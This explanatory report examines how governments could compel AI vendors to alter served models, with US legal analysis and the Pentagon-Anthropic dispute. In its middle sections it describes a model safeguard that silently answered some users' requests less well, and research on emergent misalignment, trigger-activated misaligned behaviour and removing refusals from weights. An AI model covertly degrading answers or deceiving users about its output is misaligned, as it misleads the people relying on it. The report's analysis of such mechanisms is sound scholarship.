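# When a government makes an AI vendor change a model its customers rely on

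## What it means for a state to make a vendor change a model

Many organisations use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending text over the internet to a vendor, a company that runs the model and sends text back. The vendor can change the model whenever it likes, and a government with power over the vendor can order or press it to do so. A change made under such an order or pressure is a compelled modification, and the vendor's customers, the organisations that depend on the model, may never hear of it.

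Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claim letters and draft replies. Its software calls the vendor's application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. Each request contains the name of a model, the insurer's own instructions and one letter. The insurer tested the model for some weeks before using it on real claims, and designed its human checks around the mistakes it saw. It has no copy of the model, only a name and a record of how the model under that name behaved during testing.

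### The layers of a served model

A model's name covers several parts, which together are called the served model. The core is the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Vendors add instructions, filters and switching rules, and the reply the insurer gets depends on all of these parts. The speeds below are rough estimates and count only engineering time.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What the customer sees |
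| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The developer, or another firm that holds a copy and may alter it | Days for a light round of further training, months for a new model | Nothing, unless the vendor issues a new model name |
| Hidden instructions, text that goes in ahead of the customer's request | The vendor, and any firm between vendor and customer | Minutes | Nothing, unless the vendor publishes them |
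| Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers | The vendor or a reseller | Hours for a new threshold, days for a new classifier | A refusal or a notice, if the vendor chooses to send one |
| Routing, the choice of which model handles a request | The vendor, and any firm in between | Minutes | A model name in the response, which the firm doing the routing also controls |
| Answer settings, such as randomness, length and reasoning effort | The vendor; the customer for some of them | Minutes | Usually nothing |
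| Search sources, the sites a model may read before it answers | The vendor or its search supplier | Minutes | The links the model used, but not the ones it never got |

A state that wanted a quick change would leave the model's weights alone, as vendors do when they fix their own problems. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the US company Anthropic's tests and safeguards for the two models, reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones had. Anthropic dealt with most of this by rewriting the hidden instructions on its chat site, and left the fix in training for future models. Customers using the API would not have received the rewrite, because it changed only the chat site's instructions.

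Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, also show how much the outer layers can change a model's behaviour. Fable 5, the public model, has extra classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5, available only to vetted partners, has the relevant ones removed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work at the command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a classifier was triggered and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed the task.

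Blocking search sources gets less attention than using classifiers, but the mechanism is just as simple. When Anthropic tested the new model with web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam so that the model could not look up the answers. A government could require a vendor to block newspapers in the same way.

### Pinned versions and the chain of suppliers

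Customers build on stable behaviour, so vendors offer pinned versions, which are model names that they promise will keep pointing to the same model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change a pinned model's weights or "configuration" and to ship any update under a new name. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which is the code that picks each next piece of text from the model's candidates. Anthropic says that a change in one of these is the most likely cause if a pinned model starts to behave differently. A vendor could therefore carry out a government's order by changing a classifier or the router, without breaking its promise about the pinned version.

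Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 24 June 2026 records an update to `chat-latest`, a name that points to whatever fast model ChatGPT currently uses. Customers can't tell from the format of a name whether the model behind it can change. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the newest dated version, while its `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version.

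A model's name can also keep working after the model is retired. After retiring `gemini-3.5-flash`, Google began sending requests for it to `gemini-3.6-flash` and announced this in its changelog. Customers do not always learn of such a switch from an announcement. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that a date-stamped version had become less detailed and less correct, and asked whether somebody had quietly redirected it. A reply confirmed the redirection.

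Often the customer does not deal with the developer. A developer trains the model, a cloud company resells it, an application maker builds a product on it, and the customer buys the product. Resellers may promise to pass the model on unchanged. AWS's *Available models* lists the same Claude models under the same names as Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, documentation from October 2025, describes a choice on Amazon's and Google's clouds between global endpoints, which send a request wherever there is capacity, and regional endpoints, which keep it within a geographic area. That choice affects which governments have power over the machines involved.

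Application makers tend to disclose less. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a forum post to the makers of a coding platform, a customer had to ask whether the product used a pinned version or a name that could be switched to another version, because the underlying model was about to be retired. In *Incorrect gemini-2.5-pro-exp-3-25 model listed or running*, a user of another coding tool reported that the menu offered one model but the pop-up label showed a different one running. These are single complaints, and neither establishes which model answered.

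*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 20 relays, services that resell access to many vendors' models through one API. A relay decrypts each request before passing it on, so it can rewrite the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer. The study compared the relays' answers to knowledge questions with those from the official APIs. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave measurably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. When the test was repeated 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairings of relay and model, a measurable difference had appeared or disappeared in seven. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill) than the official API did for identical requests. Either hidden instructions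 or inflated counts could explain the surplus. The sample was small and not random, so the rates may not hold for relays in general. When several intermediaries handle a request, a strange answer alone is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

Any company in this chain that can alter the served model counts as a vendor for the purpose of a compelled modification. A government needs power over only one of them to compel the change.

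### Four conditions

A change to a served model is a compelled modification when all of these hold:

- a public authority demanded it;
- a penalty, or a credible threat of one, stood behind the demand;
- the model's behaviour changed as a result;
- a customer was relying on the model.

The authority can be a ministry, a regulator, a court or a prosecutor, in the customer's own country or another. The change can be made at any layer of the system, so an order that a vendor satisfies with two lines of hidden instructions counts as much as one that takes a new training run. The definition requires that customers rely on the model because the harm in question is to someone who tested a tool, organised work around the results, and now has a different tool. A compelled change still counts if the vendor announces it, although the customer can then test again or leave.

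Four related cases fall outside this definition. The most common is a change the vendor makes for its own reasons, such as Google's redirections. A customer such as the insurer cannot tell this from a compelled change by testing alone, because comparing old answers with new can show that the model changed but not who wanted it to.

Withdrawing a model removes access to it without changing its behaviour. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025, lists Russia, Turkey and China among the states that block certain AI services entirely. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Customers whose requests fail know at once that something is wrong. But withdrawal can also leave customers with a changed model, because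 many systems automatically replace a missing model with another. If the vendor's router does this under the old name and without notice, customers may not know that the model has changed.

A demand for user data also leaves the model and its answers unchanged, though it is a serious matter for the user's privacy. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) treats such demands separately from demands to restrict what an AI service produces or can do, and describes a US case in which investigators sought to identify a ChatGPT user from particular prompts.

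Lastly, a vendor may openly sell a version adapted to one country's rules, as with national versions of ChatGPT. Customers who sign up for it know what they are getting. If the vendor moved existing customers onto it because a state insisted, that would be a compelled modification.

### Orders, purchasing conditions and informal influence

Of the four conditions, the threat of a penalty is the hardest to judge, because governments influence companies in many ways that fall short of an order. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, civil society organizations, investors and academics that works on free expression and privacy, sorts government interventions in AI into five kinds. "Hard" governance is binding law, regulation and court rulings. "Soft" governance is non-binding standards and principles. Investment is public money, or private money that the state steers.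 Procurement and usage covers what governments buy and the terms they attach. The fifth kind, diffuse and informal interventions, ranges from energy policy to jawboning, in which officials pressure a company without using a formal power.

Orders are hard governance. The Global Network Initiative cites China and Russia, which require model outputs to be filtered according to their own definitions of illegal content, including political content. A vendor that ignores such a rule breaks the law, so the rule clearly carries a threat. The other conditions must still be met, however, and a customer who bought a model that was already filtered has suffered no change. Soft governance and investment rarely carry a threat, and when they don't, the vendor's response is its own choice.

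Purchasing conditions are harder to classify. A US executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" limits federal contracts to systems free of "top-down ideological bias". A government that sets such terms is acting as a buyer, and the vendor can build a separate version for it or forgo the sale. Losing one sale is too minor to count as a penalty; otherwise every large buyer's specification would be a compelled modification. A threat that goes beyond the sale, such as barring the vendor from other companies' contracts, does count. In an awkward case between these two, the vendor changes the one model everybody uses because that is cheaper than maintaining two. Under this definition, the change is not compelled, even though it alters the insurer's model to suit a government.

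Whether informal influence compels a change depends on the case. The brief's examples include a Missouri attorney general who threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias, and members of Congress who wrote to xAI about antisemitic and violent posts from its chatbot Grok. An investigation is a penalty of sorts even if it leads to no further action, so a vendor that altered its model to avoid one would have made a compelled modification. A letter of concern is much weaker pressure unless its signatories attach a consequence. Informal pressure may leave no written record, in which case outsiders have little evidence beyond the timing of the change.

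### What a state might want changed

Some of the changes a state might want are easier for customers to notice than others. Making the model refuse more requests is the easiest change to arrange, because the vendor only needs to add a classifier. It is also the easiest to notice for anyone whose work involves the forbidden topic.

Customers are less likely to notice a model refusing less than one refusing more. The vendor can switch off a classifier that causes refusals, as Anthropic does for its Mythos 5 partners, but has to retrain the model if the refusals were trained into it. Our insurer never asks for anything dangerous, so it would carry on as before. But a company that offers the model to the public relies on those refusals, and would learn of the change from its users.

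Hidden instructions, the choice of search sources or training can slant a model's answers. Each answer may read well on its own, so people can detect the slant only by comparing many answers on the affected subjects with what the model used to write.

A state can also make a vendor give worse output to chosen targets, such as a foreign ministry or a company under sanctions. The vendor already knows which account each request comes from, so it can easily single out the target. Other customers would find nothing wrong when they tested the model, and to the target the change would look like a temporary drop in quality.

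### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A vendor has already built most of what that last aim would require, with no state involved. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against people using it to develop rival frontier models, through work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 openly handed cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. When the new safeguard applied, it would instead answer the request itself but less well, with no sign to the user that it was doing so.

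Anthropic has since replaced the passage in its system card that described this. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, preserves part of the original, which named two of the methods. Prompt modification rewrites what the model reads. Steering vectors are numbers that the vendor adds to a model's internal state while it runs, to push it towards or away from a kind of answer. Neither method changes the weights. In the current card, Anthropic calls the first version a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs of distress, so a crude attempt to degrade a model silently may leave traces that a more careful one does not.

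Anthropic said the safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), but the effect varied by customer. A team building a training system could have encountered the safeguard all day, while an insurer would probably never have encountered it. Protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted that people also worried they had paid for answers the vendor had deliberately weakened.

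Anthropic apologised and kept the restriction but made it visible. Its changelog records the switch on 11 June. In the apps, a request that triggers the classifier now goes to the latest Claude Opus model and the user gets a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation for its earlier secrecy, which was that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. People who can see a safeguard can probe it and work around it, so a visible one has to cover more requests. A government that wanted to hinder one group without affecting everyone else would have the same reason to keep a change secret.

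Under the four conditions, the safeguard was not a compelled modification, because no authority demanded it and Anthropic faced no penalty for leaving it out. It was also not strictly a change, since Fable 5 was released with it. The only real change to the model came when Anthropic replaced the safeguard, which took two days and left the model's name the same. The episode does show that a leading vendor could weaken answers on selected subjects, hide this from the people asking, and quickly replace the mechanism with another. Critics were reacting to a paragraph in a 319-page document that Anthropic had chosen to publish, and nobody had found the safeguard by looking at the answers.

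## Whether US law lets the government order a model retrained

Anthropic chose to put the hidden safeguard into Fable 5. If the US government wanted to order such a change, it would most likely use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to drop contract terms against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published a day later by a University of Minnesota law professor, argued that what the law allows depends on exactly what the government demands. On this reading, the government can lawfully have its order for an existing model filled ahead of other customers' orders. Its right to take that model free of the vendor's contract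 terms is arguable, and its case for forcing the vendor to retrain the model is the weakest.

The power at issue is in Title I of the Defense Production Act. When national defence requires it, the president can make businesses accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

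The argument for a retraining order goes like this:

- The DPA covers AI models and the work of making them.
- Title I lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate its services on conditions that the president sets.
- Retraining a model is one of the services that the president can require.

### Whether the Act covers AI

The claim that the DPA covers AI is the easiest to defend. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, relied on the DPA to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* called this overreach, arguing that nobody had yet proved AI vital to national defence. That objection is weak now that the Pentagon buys frontier models. The Act also lets the president designate a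 technology as essential to defence, so a court would probably defer to the president on this point. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, treated existing law as a real means of governing AI well before the dispute, and his *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) urged policymakers to learn what tools they already had.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information. Requiring a company to report on a model doesn't restrict how the company builds it. The order is therefore good evidence that the Act covers AI, but not that Title I lets the government control a model's design.

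A better objection is that a trained model is not scarce. Before using Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for the Act, has said that the DPA "should be trying to manage scarcity". Computing power is scarce, but a vendor can copy a trained model at almost no cost. The objection would apply more strongly to an order that altered the model every customer uses than to an order for a separate military copy.

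### Three different demands

Under priority access, the government can require a vendor to serve its requests before anyone else's. Agencies use this power routinely in defence purchasing, including for software, and Rozenshtein treats it as settled. An insurer that uses the same model might wait longer for answers, but they would still come from the model it tested.

The government could demand *the same model without the vendor's contractual limits*, which would change the terms of use but not the weights. It would argue that this is the same product, and would rely on the president's power to allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as defence requires. Anthropic could answer that its usage limits are part of the service, and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. It could also point to a federal regulation that lets a company reject a priority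 order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government. He also cites the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side is certain to win. The allocation power has hardly been used since the Korean War, so a court would have little past practice to guide it.

An order for a retrained model would require the vendor to make something new. The same regulation lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If the department did so, the vendor would have to persuade a court that the statute itself does not authorize such an order.

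Baker's reading helps the vendor there. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the DPA can force a company to accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, replies that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress gave the executive a vast power through vague words, also helps the vendor. The Supreme Court had just used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

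The government can point out that Congress plainly authorised some compulsion of industry in the DPA, which makes the doctrine harder to apply to the Act than to a statute with no such purpose. It can also argue that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. If a court rejected both arguments, the president would have little other authority to rely on, because the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills in wartime without authority from Congress.

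None of this would help a customer much while the case was running. Rozenshtein expects a vendor to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. By then the vendor could already have changed the served model's outer layers. The DPA also protects a company from liability for damages caused by obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so an insurer whose vendor broke a promise about a pinned version would probably have no claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section containing this protection among the few that never expire.

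### Whether a retrained model is a new product

The rejection rule and Baker's reading both protect a company from having to supply something new, so it matters a good deal whether a retrained model is new. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that it is, because the safeguards a developer trains into a model shape how it reasons. They say removing those safeguards yields "a fundamentally different system" whose behaviour nobody can predict. They are lawyers and cite no experiments, but researchers have run some relevant ones.

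In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending harmful acts or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class also stayed normal, so the apparent bad intent in the examples mattered more than the code. In another version of the experiment, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

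In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, but 99% were coherent, so the models did not look broken. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

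These results show that narrow training can alter behaviour far from its target. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a government order, because a defence ministry that wants fewer refusals would have no reason to train on insecure code. Betley and colleagues also tested a closer match, models trained to comply with harmful requests. Those models accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code models did, yet they rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions.

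In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that drove refusals. When they edited the weights to remove it, the models largely stopped refusing. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless training examples could restore a model that narrow training had made misaligned.

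Lee and colleagues are right that retraining can have unintended effects, but they go too far in treating it as certain to produce a fundamentally different system. A vendor could probably remove some refusals and leave most of the model's measured abilities intact. That is only partly reassuring for a customer, because standard test scores can hold steady while behaviour the customer never measured gets worse.

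A court might care less about the experiments than about what the vendor sells. Under its promise about pinned versions, Anthropic would have to give retrained weights a new name, which would make them a separate item in its catalogue. But Lee and colleagues note that Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, a version trained for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. The government could argue that training special versions is therefore a service Anthropic performs. Anthropic's best answer would be that it chose which restrictions to relax and never offered to relax the two in dispute.

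The Claude Gov example also shows how an order might not affect other customers. If the vendor trained a separate copy for the government, the insurer's model would stay the same, so the order would not be a compelled modification for the insurer. It would be one if the order required the vendor to serve the retrained weights under the model name that all customers use.

### The Apple case

The government has tried before to make a company write software to bypass its own product's protections. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of an attacker in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The phone imposed delays between passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. The order required Apple to write a version of its operating system without these obstacles, so that the FBI could try every passcode by machine.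 Apple refused and asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In a New York drug case, a magistrate judge refused a similar request, finding that the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government dropped the California case in March after opening the phone with outside help. No appeals court ruled on whether Apple had to write the software.

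The Apple episode is of limited help to vendors as a precedent. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI did, because the DPA expressly grants a power to compel industry, while the All Writs Act fills gaps in procedure. One of Apple's main arguments, that complying would be too burdensome, might also be weaker for an AI vendor, since light retraining is quick. Still, the New York judge was reluctant to infer a power that Congress had not granted, which resembles the argument about major questions. A change to a shared model could also reach every customer at once, whereas Apple's software was meant to run on one phone.

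### Whether training a model is speech

Apple also argued that an order to write code would violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The case ended before a judge decided the point. An AI vendor could make a stronger version of this argument. Anthropic trains Claude using a written set of principles, and choosing what a model will and won't write looks much like editing. On this view, an order to train those principles out would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, can be protected expression even when software carries them out.

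The government can also cite *Moody*. Justice Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a platform handed the decisions to an AI system, because a human might no longer be making the expressive choice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. And in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The justices reasoned that hosting a recruiter is conduct, and that nobody would mistake the recruiter's views for the university's. A government lawyer could similarly argue that supplying a model for internal military use is conduct, and that nobody would mistake the model's output for the vendor's views.

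The purpose of the order would probably matter most. To almost any judge, an order to make a public chatbot favour the government's policies would look like compelled speech, while an order to make a private copy of a model identify vehicles in satellite images would not. An order to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance work would fall somewhere between the two. The compelled-speech objection is also primarily the vendor's to raise, so it does little for a customer if the vendor complies quietly.

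### Deletion orders and "truthful outputs"

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly required companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its face recognition feature and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' images. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, covered algorithms built on children's data, and a 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered face recognition in shops.

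Because these cases were settled, no court had to decide how far the FTC's power extends. The FTC was also penalizing companies for how they had obtained their data, which is very different from telling a vendor how its model should behave. A customer could still end up with a changed model, because a vendor that had to delete one would want to replace it with a model trained on other data, and might keep the old name.

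The federal government has objected to state laws that might change what models produce. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". He also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. His example was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results to avoid affecting groups differently.

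Colorado's legislators required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. They did not prescribe any outputs, and left companies to work out how to comply. The strongest point on the federal side is that a company might well adjust a statistically accurate prediction to do so. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and a court would have to accept the theory about deception.

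That theory is also awkward for the federal government. If a vendor deceives its customers by selling them a model that Colorado made it alter, it arguably also deceives them by altering a model for the Pentagon and keeping the old name. The DPA's liability provision might protect a vendor acting under a formal order, but a vendor that had given in to a threat would find it much harder to invoke.

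### The renewal of the Act in 2026

Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, a date Congress had set in its annual defence law for that fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Congress renewed it for ten weeks. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed only the Act's expiry date, to 11 December, so it added no conditions on AI. President Trump signed the stopgap spending law in early September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the law extended.

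On 5 December the DPA was six days from expiring. The White House was preparing for another stopgap funding bill, which would run until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). That bill could also extend the DPA, as the last one did.

The House committee did vote on one AI proposal, in March. An amendment by Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would have barred the government from blacklisting companies that refuse to let it use high-risk technology in ways that could harm US citizens. The committee rejected it 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, objected that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not settle the question in this bill. The amendment dealt with retaliation against companies that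 refuse, and would not clearly have stopped the president from ordering such a company to retrain its model.

The committee then approved a longer-term renewal by 41 votes to 0. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Act to 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies freely, so this may not limit Title I much. The bill's changes to Title I do not mention AI, but several would affect a dispute over a model. Companies could challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the maximum fine would rise to $100,000. The president could also waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If a model counted as a critical technology, that waiver might remove the rule that lets vendors reject orders for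 things they don't supply. But the bill would also give preference to off-the-shelf software in purchases made with DPA funds, which would make a specially retrained model harder to justify.

By August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Davidson proposed adding the whole bill to the next annual defence law (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), and Hill filed a shorter amendment that would only move the expiry date to 2031. Congress had not finished that defence law by early December.

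The previous one does contain a sentence about altering models. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* reproduces the text and summarises it as a ban on intelligence officers directing vendors to make a model favour a particular viewpoint. The wording is narrower, providing only that Congress's new rules on AI testing and policy in the intelligence agencies do not authorise such a direction. An official who had that power under another law would keep it, and the section does not affect the Pentagon's other offices or the president's powers under Title I.

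## Pressure without an order

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did. Instead he relied on the government's position as a customer, which makes it harder to say whether he was compelling the company, because a buyer may turn down a product for almost any reason. A lost sale is too small a penalty to count as compulsion, but on one afternoon in February 2026 the government both stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to cut off its business with other companies.

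### From a contract term to a ban

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

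On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all vendors, telling the department in a memorandum on AI strategy to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which it buys AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Two days after the meeting, Amodei answered publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

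At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations, under two different statutes, are dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

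### Which penalties went beyond a purchase

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch vendors. The designations also kept Claude out of other contractors' work for the department. That step is hard to classify on its own, because a buyer can reasonably refuse a product containing a component it distrusts. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" is much easier to classify. Read literally, it would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

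Judge Lin drew a similar distinction. Under the First Amendment, the government has more freedom as an employer or a buyer than as a sovereign. The measures against Anthropic extended well beyond the government's own supply chain, and she treated them as acts of a sovereign. She also thought officials wanted to make a public example of the company, which would only make sense as a way to deter others, presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

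The February ultimatum is better evidence of compulsion than the ban. Hegseth offered to withhold the designation if Anthropic signed, but if Anthropic was a likely saboteur, signing would not have made it safe. The government later made this point in court, arguing that it feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights were.

A public authority made a demand and threatened a serious penalty, but the result was not a compelled modification of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon wanted a change to the contract. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. If the company had signed, the Pentagon could have kept running the same weights.

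The pressure did lead one company that built on Claude to switch to a competitor's model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, after the president had banned Claude from every agency. That company counts as a vendor because it decided which model its customer received. The switch comes close to a compelled modification, although the customer was part of the same government that had made the demand. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

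### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the two statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The other statute, section 3252, is an older law on defence purchasing.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
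| What they might do to a product or system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Which court ruled | The federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is doing neither. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She reasoned that if a vendor became an "adversary" by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the word would no longer limit the secretary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures,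 and the record contained no sign that Hegseth had. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.

After Lin ruled, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, put the government's case well. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that military planners face real uncertainty when a vendor they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This concern applies even if the vendor isn't malicious, because commanders need to know beforehand what a tool will do, and a vendor with firm principles may be harder to predict on this point than one with none.

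A similar argument won in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a vendor's reasons are irrelevant. According to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

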